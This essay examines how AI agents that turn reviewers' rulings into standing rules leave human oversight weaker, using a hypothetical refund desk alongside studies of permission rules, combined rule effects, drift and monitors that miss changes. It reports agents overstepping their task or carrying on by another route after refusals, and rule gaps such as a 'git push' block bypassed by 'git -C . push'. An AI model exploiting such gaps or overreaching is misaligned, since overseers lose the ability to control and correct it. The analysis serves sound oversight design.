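# Human oversight when AI systems escalate fewer and fewer cases

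## How human decisions become rules and escalations fall

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and correct it. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. In a common arrangement called oversight by exception, the agent handles routine cases itself and passes the rest to a person. Companies and researchers have built such agents for customer service, invoices, network repair and programming.

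An escalation happens when the system stops and passes a case to a person to decide. A reviewer is a person who decides escalated cases or checks cases the system has already decided. The escalation rate is the share of all cases that the system escalates in a given period. A cleared case is one the system decided without escalating it. Some cleared cases are missed cases, which a competent reviewer would have wanted to see or would have decided differently.

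In many of these systems, a reviewer's decision on one case can also become a standing rule. Once a person approves the rule, the system can decide a whole class of cases without escalating them. Each standing rule removes some future cases from the reviewer's queue, and after enough of them the queue is nearly empty.

### One refund becomes a rule

At a hypothetical company, an agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month. In month 1, it escalates 2,000 of them (20%) to four reviewers, or 500 each.

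One request concerns a €30 phone case. The courier's tracking shows a delivery, the customer reports that nothing came, and no rule covers the conflict, so the agent stops. A reviewer opens the order history, finds a customer of six years with no earlier claims, and grants the refund. The agent then drafts a general version: refund any order under €50 that a customer reports missing, whatever the tracking shows, provided the customer has made no such claim in the past year. The reviewer approves the draft. When similar requests arrive the following week, the agent pays them and nobody sees them. (The six years, which may well have swayed the reviewer, did not make it into the rule.)

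By month 18 the agent works under 140 standing rules and escalates 20 requests out of 10,000, or 0.2%. Each of the four reviewers gets five, roughly one a week.

If the rules cover a share C of incoming cases, the escalation rate is 1 − C. Each new rule that covers cases no earlier rule covers raises C and so lowers the rate. Common kinds of request turn up early, so the first rules lower the rate much more than later ones do. The rate rises again only if new kinds of request appear or someone withdraws or narrows a rule. A rule that decides cases wrongly lowers the rate as much as a good rule of the same breadth, and an over-broad rule lowers it more.

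### Agents that already work this way

*Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest step-by-step account of the cycle. It describes a Google Cloud framework with a working implementation for invoices. An expert reviews one case and describes in ordinary language what the agent got wrong, and a language model drafts a rule from that description. Ordinary program code, which the model cannot bypass, then checks that the draft has a valid format, matches the case it came from, and does not also catch unrelated cases in a sample. If the draft catches too much, the model adds conditions, such as a vendor's name or a range of amounts, and the checks run again, up to three times. If it still catches too much, the expert sees a warning beside the draft. A rule takes effect only after the expert approves it.

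In Agent Gym the process starts when the expert finds an error, whereas with the refund agent it starts when the agent stops and asks. In both, one person's judgement of one case then becomes a condition that software applies to every later case. The framework records who approved each rule, when, and for which cases, and anyone with access can switch a rule off. It does not yet have a queue for reviewing old rules, a way to track how each rule performs, or a policy for retiring rules, all of which Omran and colleagues list as future work. The paper shows that the cycle can be built but gives no figures on how many cases experts stop seeing.

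*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a production system for network repair at a major cloud provider. The system records engineers' commands, decisions and checks as they fix faults, looks for patterns across similar incidents, and turns the patterns into playbooks with explicit preconditions and steps. It tests the playbooks against historical data before using them. The agent's authority then grows by level. At level 0, the agent suggests an action and a person carries it out. At level 1, it acts after approval. At level 2, it acts and a person reviews the result afterwards. At level 3, it handles approved categories with no person involved, and level 4 lets it refine its own procedures. Malik reports that the agent resolves over 90% of well-understood failures alone, in minutes rather than the hours engineers took. Unfamiliar incidents still go to people.

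Malik's design also drops the agent to a lower level for any category in which failures pass a threshold. This safeguard depends on the system detecting its failures, which is unusually easy in network repair because the agent can test a device after fixing it. A refund desk has no such test, and a wrongly refused refund looks the same in the log as a rightly refused one.

A human decision can also become a rule within a couple of seconds. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wants to run a project's tests with the command "npm test", the user can approve it just once or also tell Claude Code not to ask again for "npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any text. The second choice turns one approval into a rule that covers every command matching the pattern and holds in later sessions on the same code repository. Claude Code offers this option only when the prompt can display everything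 the new rule would allow, which protects users who read the prompt. New users let Claude Code run entirely on automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a press report on a study by Anthropic.

In other designs, the decline is intended. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose a separate software component that handles every request for a human decision. They argue that repeated approval of similar actions may show that the system can safely take over those decisions, while frequent overrides may call for tighter constraints. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes rules built from the decisions of experts who audit waybills, the documents that travel with freight. Auditors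 still review every case, but the plan is for high-confidence cases to "gradually bypass human review" as accuracy improves.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, two terms people often use interchangeably. Control is operational. It aims to prevent failures by acting before or during the system's work, through measures such as a spending limit, a blocked action or a person who must approve a payment. Oversight either happens after the fact, as when someone audits past decisions, or sits at the level of policy and governance, as when someone asks whether the limits are still the right ones. It mostly aims to find failures, repair them and make the next ones less likely, and Manheim and Homewood hold that it cannot exist without the ability to detect failures.

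Under these definitions, a standing rule and a reviewer's approval of a single refund are both controls. Oversight would be someone examining last month's decisions under the 140 rules. A company can therefore add controls every month while doing less oversight.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a test for whether approving a rule counts as oversight. It distinguishes a person who acts as a gate, without whom the process yields no decision, from a person who acts as a switch, able to redirect a process that otherwise runs without them. In month 1 the refund reviewers are a gate for 2,000 requests, and each approved rule turns them into a switch for one more class of requests. On this account, setting limits in advance can still be a form of correction, but only if the person can inspect how the system then behaves and revise the limits; otherwise it is only a design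 choice.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They describe monitoring as an "ongoing process" and say oversight need not happen case by case. A radiologist who corrects one report is overseeing the system, and so is a designer who watches its performance over weeks and retrains the model.

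Oversight is the continuing ability to know what a system does and to change it, so a signature from fourteen months ago shows only that someone had that ability then.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which risks are present and what would reduce them. Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and carry it through, including staying attentive. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risks. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

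Reviewers who approve rules keep their causal power, since they can usually narrow or delete those rules too, even when few cases are escalated. Approving rules does not give reviewers fitting intentions. Those intentions do not obviously depend on a steady stream of cases, though a dull job may weaken them.

Epistemic access is different because it requires fresh cases. On the day of approval, the reviewer knew the phone-case dispute, the wording of the rule and perhaps how it performed on some old requests. The reviewer can't tell from these which requests the rule is clearing in month 18, or whether customers have learned that a missing-parcel claim under €50 is always paid. Knowledge of this kind can go out of date even when nobody changes the system. In an example from Manheim and Homewood, a self-driving car may rely on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain, but that safeguard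 disappears when the car starts carrying children on their own.

Overseers also need cases to maintain their self-control, because it is hard to stay attentive when little happens. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Five refund requests a month would probably not hold a reviewer's attention either.

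Reviewers could also get fresh cases from complaints, appeals, or cleared requests in the log. But escalations reach them by default, whereas somebody has to decide to set up the other channels.

### Why a low rate settles so little

These systems are meant to reduce escalations, so a falling escalation rate is not in itself bad news. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) makes this aim explicit. Its method tests candidate delegation rules on pilot data, keeps those that pass a statistical test of quality, and picks the one with the highest estimated automation rate. If no candidate passes, cases go to people. It seems right to maximise automation only among rules that meet the quality requirement. However, the quality guarantee depends on the pilot, and the chosen rule stays fixed in use.

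Escalating more cases is not always safer. Reviewers tire, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that the safest escalation rate is lower than sending them everything. Even a rested reviewer may approve actions that overstep an agent's task. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 35 participants set standing rules for an agent, which cut the average number of permission prompts from 18 to 10.9. The agent attempted 245 actions that overstepped its task. The rules blocked 31, allowed 15 and sent 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Most of the overreach that went ahead therefore had a person's explicit consent. The sessions were short, and participants chose their rules by category instead of deriving them from past cases, so the numbers will not carry over to a refund desk, but they are evidence against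 assuming that an escalated case is safe.

The refund company's escalation rate would be 0.2% whether all 140 rules still decided as the reviewers would or thirty of them no longer fit the requests they cover. If the rules do match the reviewers' judgment, customers get their money sooner and four people no longer have to decide the same kind of missing-parcel claim hundreds of times. Weber and Taneja (2026) describe the same ambiguity in *The Digital Apprentice*, which proposes a design where an agent earns autonomy skill by skill. Promotion requires, among other things, that the share of outputs needing human correction has fallen and is below a ceiling, and that a person signs off. They acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

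*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what cleared cases can include. It studied a real customer service agent on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024, with human supervisors assigned to the agent's chats. Of 11,069 chats, a monitoring algorithm escalated 44.1% for technical reasons and 8.6% because the customer was frustrated or doubtful. Supervisors took over another 12.3% before the algorithm had flagged anything. The remaining 35.0% finished without a supervisor stepping in. The invented refund agent's 20% in month 1 looks modest by comparison.

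Those supervisors could step in early because they could see chats that nothing had flagged. At the refund desk in month 18, nobody is looking at the other 9,980 requests. In the chats that the agent handled without escalating to a person, customers came back about the same problem no more often than in comparable chats that people handled, but they rated the service 0.858 points lower on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings more to the agent's manner than to its solutions, and newer agents may well do better.

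The percentage also doesn't show how many cases reviewers will see. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a rate is not an operating policy until someone states how many human cases to expect. At ten million requests a month, a rate of 0.2% would give reviewers 20,000 cases, enough to keep a large team well informed about at least the unusual part of the business. At 10,000 requests a month, the same rate would give them 20 cases.

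In month 1, each escalation got a request decided and showed one of four people what customers were asking for and how the agent interpreted it. The standing rules then decided requests without showing anyone this information. The loss may hardly matter for small refunds that the company can easily correct, if customers complain when something is wrong. It matters more when a wrongly refused customer gives up without complaining, when a mistake is hard to reverse, or when the conditions behind a rule have changed since its approval. It also matters if the 20 requests that still reach people are the hardest of the month and the people deciding them are out of practice.

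## Deciding when a human ruling may become a standing rule

A company that runs something like the refund agent can't prove that people oversee it just by showing that people approved every rule and that the agent only follows those rules. A reviewer approves a rule with certain cases in mind, usually without looking at the other rules. The rule then applies to cases nobody thought of, long after its approval and alongside 139 other rules.

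### Cases the approver did not think of

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The word "vehicle" plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, and the people who made the rule never considered the question. Hart called this feature of general rules open texture. He argued that it arises because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts and do not fully know what they want in a case until it comes up. Someone then has to make a fresh choice. In a court, this is a judge, who knows that the rule does not settle the case and gives reasons for the decision.

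The phone-case rule covers orders "that a customer reports missing". It isn't obvious whether that includes an empty box, or a parcel that the courier left with a neighbour who has since gone on holiday. A reviewer would notice the ambiguity, but software may classify such an order either way without flagging it.

A test in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* comes close to measuring this. A language model sorted software tools into categories such as spending or deleting, so that a user's rules could apply to them. It labelled ten clear tools and ten difficult ones, ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones got different action labels between runs. Doubtful labels were supposed to go to the user, but only three of the 120 tools in the full test set, which deliberately included ambiguous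 tools, scored low enough for that.

Open texture concerns unclear wording, but a clearly worded rule can also apply to the wrong case. The reviewer who approved the phone-case rule was thinking of someone who had been a customer for six years. Someone who opened an account yesterday has also made no missing-parcel claim in the past year, so that person qualifies for payment too.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give AI agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change a single project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee did not want.

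A rule's wording can also cover less than its author meant. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code that a rule blocking commands that begin with "git push" does not stop "git -C . push", which does the same thing.

### What an approval authorises, and when

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a formal account of standing approvals. They put four questions to any action an agent might take. Is it what the task calls for? Does it rest on admissible and current evidence? Does it follow a permitted method? Does the agent have the authority? The delegation envelope is the set of actions that pass all four tests:

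D_t = { a ∈ A_t : σ_t(a) ∧ ε_t(a) ∧ π_t(a) ∧ ι_t(a) }

A_t is the set of actions available at time t, the four Greek letters stand for the four tests in the order above, and ∧ means "and". The agent may act alone inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must escalate or do nothing outside it. In the paper's example, a travel agent may act alone when a trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must use airline data less than 15 minutes old, and it sends international trips to a person.

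Often nobody can be certain that all four tests hold, so a second version of the definition lets the agent act only if the probability that they do reaches a threshold. The threshold stays the same or rises as the action becomes more serious. The agent could then be allowed to issue a €10 refund but not a €1,000 one, even if the probability were the same for both.

The subscript t matters because reviewers approve a rule at a particular time. Armesto and Kolb prove that if every test becomes stricter while the set of available actions stays the same, the envelope can only shrink. The result no longer holds once someone adds a tool. Suppose the refund reviewers approved their rules when a refund meant store credit, which the company could cancel, and engineers later connect the agent to instant bank transfers. The word "refund" now covers a payment that nobody can take back. This is one form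 of drift, in which a standing rule's text stays the same while the world grows less like the one it was written for.

People can correct an outdated rule only if the system lets them change it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. The commercial agents let users change their rules over time, an option largely missing from the proposals.

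Armesto and Kolb's paper is conceptual and reports no data. They point out that "authorised" means only authorised under the policy in force, which may be bad.

### Rules that act together

Their second proposition concerns sequences of actions. A sequence (a₁, …, a_k) is authorised only if each step lies inside its own envelope and the sequence as a whole satisfies a further condition, G, which covers such things as the order of steps, cumulative risk and the separation of duties between people. For example, an organisation may allow someone to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but forbid them to do both for the same payment. Checking each step separately would not reveal a breach of this rule, because each step is authorised on its own.

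*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases of this kind. In one, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 on an item without approval and up to $250 a day in total. It makes three $90 purchases in a day. Each passes the per-item check, but no component adds up the day's total, which is $270. In another case, an insurer refers any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The check runs when the file shows $210,000. A document with a further $75,000 claim arrives later and brings the total to $285,000, but nothing repeats the check.

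In Kurady and colleagues' longest example, an insurer requires a person to review any application with three or more material exceptions. The system finds four. One component corrects an address, which removes an exception, another matches an old loss to a claim already on file, and a third dismisses a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. The final step counts one exception and does not escalate the application. They argue that components with no authority over escalation have in effect made the escalation decision. An insurer might answer that two of the three changes look like plain corrections, so the application never had three real exceptions. The purchasing example is harder to dispute. All of these are worked examples, not incidents from live systems.

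The refund desk could produce the same effect with three sensible rules. The phone-case rule refunds missing orders under €50. A second rule treats each parcel of a split shipment as its own order, so that customers can complain before the last parcel arrives. A third counts all claims made on one day as a single claim, so that one bad delivery does not damage a customer's record. A customer whose €180 order went out in four €45 parcels can now report all four missing on the same afternoon and receive €180, even though the tracking data shows they were delivered. Nobody sees the request, and no reviewer approved this combined effect of the rules.

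With 140 rules there are 9,730 possible pairs and 447,580 possible groups of three. The rules in most of these groups never apply to the same case, but nobody can read through them all to find those that do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that a system can block every prohibited outcome that arises from a combination of actions, provided that someone has listed at least one pair of action types that each outcome requires. The guarantee does not cover an outcome if its pair is missing or wrong.

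Rules are also harder to withdraw when they overlap. *AC4A* (2026) describes a permission system in which two permissions can cover the same access. Removing one may therefore leave the access in place, and the user has to keep track of the overlap.

### How many of 140 rules are sound

Suppose each rule has a 98% chance of being sound, meaning that a competent reviewer who saw the cases it decides would agree with the results. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 140 rules are sound is 0.98^140, or about 6%. The expected number of unsound rules is 140 × 0.02 = 2.8. At 99% per rule, the chance that all are sound is still only 24%. To be 95% sure that all are sound, the company would need about 99.96% per rule.

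Nobody has measured the 98%, so it may be too high or too low. Errors are probably not independent either, because a reviewer who misunderstands the returns policy is likely to approve several bad rules for the same reason. That would raise the chance that every rule is sound, but the expected number of unsound rules would still be 2.8. The calculation also considers each rule separately, so it leaves out the €180 refund.

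Each month, 1,980 requests that used to reach reviewers no longer do. If the 140 rules account for all of them and are equally broad, each rule decides about 14 requests a month. Three unsound rules would then decide about 40, twice as many as the reviewers still see, though some of those decisions would be right anyway.

### Permission rules in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the largest set of figures on the standing rules people write. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the coding agent run some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules such as "python:*", which it considers essentially equivalent. A user who wrote that rule may well have had one test script in mind, but Python runs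 whatever program it receives, so the rule lets the agent do almost anything.

It is not quite clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. The first reading fits the total better, and would mean that nearly everyone with a rule had written one that allows almost anything. The second would mean that just under half had. Either way, the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

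These figures show what people do when a rule takes seconds to write, the writer benefits from fewer interruptions, and no second person reads the rule. They do not give an error rate for a refund desk where a colleague must approve the draft and someone tests it on old cases. They also do not show harm, since a broad rule may be reasonable on a machine that holds nothing of value. Anthropic published them to argue for its own alternative, auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions and the broadest rules do not apply. Still, staff at a refund desk also have a reason to write broad rules, because a broader rule leaves them fewer cases to review.

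According to the same article, users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans probably give people more to object to, but the gap still suggests that a company would do well to have reviewers consider a proposed rule separately, with time set aside for it, rather than through a second button on the case they are trying to finish.

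### Why not decide every case separately?

Case-by-case judgement also has serious faults. Four reviewers with 500 requests each will treat similar customers differently, and their decisions will also change when they are tired at the end of the week. They may record nothing beyond a yes or a no. An auditor can read a rule, a customer can challenge it, and one correction fixes every later case. Michael and Roesner favour explicit rules enforced by ordinary code, because code is more predictable than another AI model's judgement.

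There is some evidence that written rules prevent repeated mistakes. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a software team at Microsoft that turned reviewers' comments into written instructions for its coding agents. The number of rules grew from 5 to 18 in four weeks. The study tracked nine kinds of mistake after the team had written a rule against each, and none recurred. This result covers 74 combinations of a rule and a later session, though some sessions may have offered no occasion for the mistake in question. The study covered one team and had no comparison group.

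Bad rules are applied as consistently as good ones, and Aggarwal and Ghalaty warn that incorrect rules amplify errors. A reviewer who errs in 2% of cases makes scattered mistakes, and a colleague may get the next case right, whereas an unsound rule gives the same wrong answer every time. When a language model interprets the rule's wording, unclear cases may not even get consistent answers.

The fact that rules can be inspected helps only if someone inspects them. Reading 140 rules at three minutes each takes seven hours, which a company can easily do a few times a year. The reader would catch many badly worded rules, but probably not the three that combine into a €180 refund. The advantages of rules therefore depend on how the company adopts them and on whether anyone looks at the results.

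### Adopting a rule

A company should not turn a ruling into a rule because one reviewer made it once. If reviewers have decided all n cases of a kind the same way, the true share of exceptions could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 45% after five matching rulings, 14% after twenty and 5% after 59. The desk would collect 59 rulings on missing parcels within weeks. It would need five years for a kind of request that arrives once a month, so such requests should mostly keep going to people. Twenty rulings may be enough where a mistake costs €30 and the company can reverse it.

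The formula assumes that each ruling was a separate judgement. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approvals may show an agent is ready to take over, but Salerno and colleagues conclude that such approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure and should not by themselves count as a wish to automate. In their survey, about a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. Rulings are better evidence when at least two reviewers made them without seeing the agent's suggested answer and gave their reasons. If one reviewer granted a refund because the customer was loyal and another because the courier is unreliable, their agreement does not support a single rule.

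Reviewers also need the original file. In another of Kurady and colleagues' examples, each earlier step shortens an application file a little, and an underwriter then approves the application from a summary that contains only one of the five facts that mattered. Fifty rulings on such summaries would be consistent but could all be wrong.

Someone then has to decide how general the ruling was. On the Microsoft team, the engineer who receives a comment asks whether the mistake could plausibly recur in a different context, and the team reviews the resulting rule as it would review code. A language model can draft the wording, as in Agent Gym. The reviewers who made the rulings should say how broadly they meant them to apply, because the decision alone does not show this. Salerno and colleagues note that "no" can mean "don't take this step" or "don't do this by any route", and one of their interviewees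 watched an agent carry on by another route after several refusals. Final approval should rest with a person who is accountable for the consequences of mistakes and whose own queue does not get shorter when the rule passes.

Before approval, the company can run the draft on past cases. Suppose the phone-case rule matches 160 requests that reviewers decided in month 1, of which they granted 151 and refused nine. Someone reads the nine and finds that seven came from accounts less than a month old. The company then adds a condition on account age, which restores part of what the reviewer saw in the original case and the first draft left out. It is also useful to reword a few cases without changing their substance and see whether the decisions change, a test that Armesto and Kolb propose as a measure of an envelope's stability. Past cases cannot include kinds of request that have not yet arrived,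 or show how customers will behave once they learn that the company always pays.

A standing rule should therefore have limits. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people's permission decisions depend heavily on how sensitive the data is and who receives it, so a rule about sharing information should specify both. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests that repeated approvals of messages to one recipient could become a rule for that recipient only, if the user confirms it. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), each approval has a limited scope. After the user approves a search in a sales folder, the agent may keep working there, but it must ask again before opening a settings file that may hold passwords. A refund rule needs limits on each order, each customer and the monthly total, because a limit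 on single items did not stop the three $90 purchases.

The record should let a stranger judge later whether the rule still makes sense. Aggarwal and Ghalaty's format includes the rule's scope, its reason, its date and the review comment that prompted it. It has no entry for assumptions, which are what a later reader most needs to check. A record for the phone-case rule might look like this:

| Entry | Missing-parcel rule |
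|---|---|
| Rule | Refund an order under €50 that the customer reports missing despite tracking, if the account is at least a year old and has no such claim in the past year |
| Origin | 160 rulings by four reviewers in month 1, with the nine refusals attached |
| Reason | Investigating costs more than the refund, and the courier's delivery scans are often wrong |
| Assumptions | The courier stays the same; claims stay near 160 a month; the company can cancel a refund for 14 days |
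| Limits | €50 per customer per year and €6,000 a month in total; beyond either, requests go to a reviewer |
| Approval | Name, date, and a sunset clause: a date on which the rule lapses unless someone renews it |

The next check, for interactions between rules, runs the whole rule set on past cases, with and without the new rule. A person then reads any case whose outcome changes or to which several rules apply. Two of the Microsoft team's 18 rules, for example, contradicted each other directly. One required the agents to close every resource of a certain type after use, and the other required them to leave open a network connection of that type if a shared component had supplied it. An engineer noticed the contradiction during code review, and the team narrowed the first rule. Rules that add up to a result nobody wanted are harder to find than direct contradictions, so the system should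 also recalculate totals from the original records just before it pays, when all the amounts are known.

Some kinds of case should never become rules that let the agent proceed alone. Anthropic's *permission modes* page describes actions that Claude Code does not approve automatically in any mode, even the one that skips ordinary prompts. Users can, however, switch off the prompt for dangerous deletion commands in that mode. Of the people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a machine. Only 23% would never let it delete files, perhaps because people can often restore a deleted file.

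For a refund desk, the list would include accusations of fraud, closed accounts, reports that a product injured someone, and any kind of request on which reviewers disagree. Refusals need more caution than payments because a mistaken payment appears in the accounts, while a wrongly refused customer may leave without complaining.

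## Finding out why the escalation rate fell

The refund desk escalated 20% of requests in month 1 and 0.2% in month 18. The fall has six possible causes, and several may have contributed. A better agent, rules for familiar requests and an easier mix of requests lower the rate harmlessly. Over-broad rules, a higher threshold for escalation and drift can lower the rate, or keep it low, while the agent clears requests that a reviewer should have seen.

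| Cause | Example at the refund desk | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Better system | A newer model reads courier records correctly and no longer stops over them | Reviewers who decide those requests afresh agree with the new model |
| Familiar cases now covered | The common disputes all have rules | Reviewers who decide matching requests afresh reach the same results as the rules |
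| Easier mix of cases | The shop stops selling furniture, which caused many disputes | The month 1 version of the system also escalates fewer of today's requests |
| Rule too broad | The missing-parcel rule pays someone who opened an account yesterday | The rule clears requests unlike those that reviewers ruled on, and reviewers disagree with the results |
| Raised threshold | Requests now go to a person above a fraud score of 0.9, where the limit used to be 0.7 | The settings history, and reviewers' decisions on requests that score between 0.7 and 0.9 |
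| Drift | "Scanned as returned" used to mean that an employee had seen the item | Reviewers now decide differently on requests that look the same as before |

Reviewers cannot tell from the requests they still receive why the escalation rate fell. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an AI agent on 60 cases of suspected fraud. An escalation rule that the researchers devised afterwards would have sent two of the cases (3.3%) to a person, and the agent had been wrong about both. The agent had also decided 19 of the other 58 cases wrongly, but a reviewer who saw only the two escalated cases would have thought the rule picked the right ones.

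A better system does not always escalate less. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a benchmark of 23,000 credit cases. In 15.6% of them, a data source had not responded, so the evidence was incomplete and the right response was to escalate. A basic AI pipeline decided 55.1% of these cases anyway. Adding a layer to judge the evidence and recover what was missing reduced this to 6.5%, or from about 8.6% to 1% of all cases. Removing that layer to save money might therefore lower the escalation rate while making the system worse.

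### Replaying a month of requests

A company that has kept old versions of its system can separate some of the causes without using any reviewer's time. It runs the 10,000 requests from month 18 through the model, threshold and rules from month 1, with payments switched off. Suppose 1,700 of them escalate. The same set-up escalated 2,000 requests in month 1, so an easier mix of requests explains 300 of the 1,980 escalations that have disappeared. Engineers then switch to the newer model, and escalations drop to 1,500. Adding the newer threshold reduces them to 1,100, and adding the 140 rules reduces them to 20.

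The order of the steps affects the split, because a request that both the new model and a rule would have cleared counts towards whichever the engineers add first. The replay also doesn't show whether the rules are sound or too broad. To find that out, a person has to read some of the 1,080 requests that stopped escalating at the last step.

It does show immediately whether someone changed the threshold, which people may do for reasons unrelated to the cases. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, documents an example that involves no AI. The penalty was against U.S. Bank, whose software searched transactions for signs of money laundering and raised alerts for investigators. The bank ran 22 search queries and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. For several years, its staff also tested the caps by investigating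 a sample of the alerts they had narrowly excluded. In November 2011, staff reported that an average of 50% of the transactions they had tested over the past year led to a suspicious activity report, which banks must file with the government.

In April 2012 the bank stopped the testing and kept the caps. One employee noted that the number of alerts worked depended increasingly "solely on staffing levels". When the bank later reviewed part of the period, it filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that it had missed because of its limits on alerts. The 50% applies to transactions just under the limits, and the share was probably lower further down. Still, a cap is more dangerous than a fixed threshold, because under a cap the escalation rate falls automatically whenever business grows.

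U.S. Bank also had an overly broad rule that stopped the queries from raising another alert on an account for 90 days after the last one, however suspicious the new activity looked. The rule was presumably meant to spare investigators duplicates. A 2013 review of just three queries found that it had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been worth investigating.

### Changes in the requests and changes in the right answer

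Drift is harder to find, because nobody has changed a setting. Let x be everything the system records about a request, and y the decision a competent reviewer would reach with all the facts. The requests that arrive at time t then follow a probability distribution with two parts:

p_t(x, y) = p_t(x) · p_t(y | x)

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines concept drift as any change in this distribution between two dates. Virtual drift is a change in p(x), meaning that different requests arrive. Real drift is a change in p(y | x), meaning that the right answer has changed for requests that look the same. Either can make a standing rule fit the world less well than it did when someone approved it.

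Write e(x) = 1 if the system escalates a request with record x and e(x) = 0 if it clears it, and let r(x) be the decision it then makes. The escalation rate E and the share of requests that the system clears with the wrong decision, M, are

E_t = Σ p_t(x) · e(x)

M_t = Σ p_t(x) · (1 − e(x)) · P_t(y ≠ r(x) | x)

where both sums run over all possible records x. The right answer y appears in M but not in E. If the right answers change and the mix of requests stays the same, wrong decisions can multiply while the escalation rate does not move at all.

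Suppose one of the refund desk's rules is to pay as soon as the record shows "item scanned as returned". When reviewers approved the rule, employees opened each parcel and scanned the item. The company has since installed drop-off lockers where customers do the scanning. Employees used to scan 900 of the 1,000 returns each month, and the other 100 went to reviewers. Nine of the 900 scanned parcels turned out to hold the wrong item or nothing. Now 990 returns have a scan and only ten escalate, but 59 of those 990 parcels hold the wrong item or nothing. Escalations have dropped by 90%, and wrong refunds have risen more than sixfold.

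Both kinds of drift occur here. More requests carry a scan, which is virtual drift and explains the fall in escalations. A scan is also weaker evidence than before, which is real drift and explains most of the extra errors. If customers had scanned exactly as many parcels as employees did, the escalation rate would not have changed. Real drift alone therefore never lowers the escalation rate, but it does make an old, low rate misleading.

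Automatic monitors that don't receive outcomes can also miss a change in which answers are correct. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports a test on 1.37 million loans made by the American lender Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. A simple model was trained on the 2008 loans to predict defaults, and four monitors tracked the borrowers' data and the model's scores in later years. To imitate real drift, Solozobov reversed the recorded outcomes of 3% of loans in the first monitored year, rising to 25%, and changed nothing else. In all ten years, every monitor gave exactly the same reading as it had without the reversals. This result was guaranteed because the monitors never receive outcomes, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the theory. Even on the unaltered data, the combined alarm stayed at its highest level from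 2011 onwards because borrowers and lending standards had changed. An operator would therefore have seen a constant alarm from 2011, with no sign that up to a quarter of the outcomes had been reversed.

An agent that escalates whenever it is unsure does no better. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of models that rank shares, proves that if only the right answers change, no score computed from the inputs can detect the change better than chance. An agent's confidence is such a score. In practice a change often leaves other traces, such as scans at midnight, which a monitor might catch. Fraudsters try not to leave any. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attackers who change their fraud while keeping the statistical profile of honest transactions.

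A monitor that has the right answers can detect real drift, but slowly. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared detectors on artificial data streams in which the date and type of each change were known. A detector that tracked only the inputs missed every real drift. Oda's own monitor, which tracks inputs and right answers separately, identified every change correctly. In one test it needed about 1,300 labelled cases to detect a real drift, and late labels delayed the alarm. A refund desk with 20 escalations a month would take more than five years to collect that many cases. They would also all be escalated requests, while the rule causes harm among the cleared ones.

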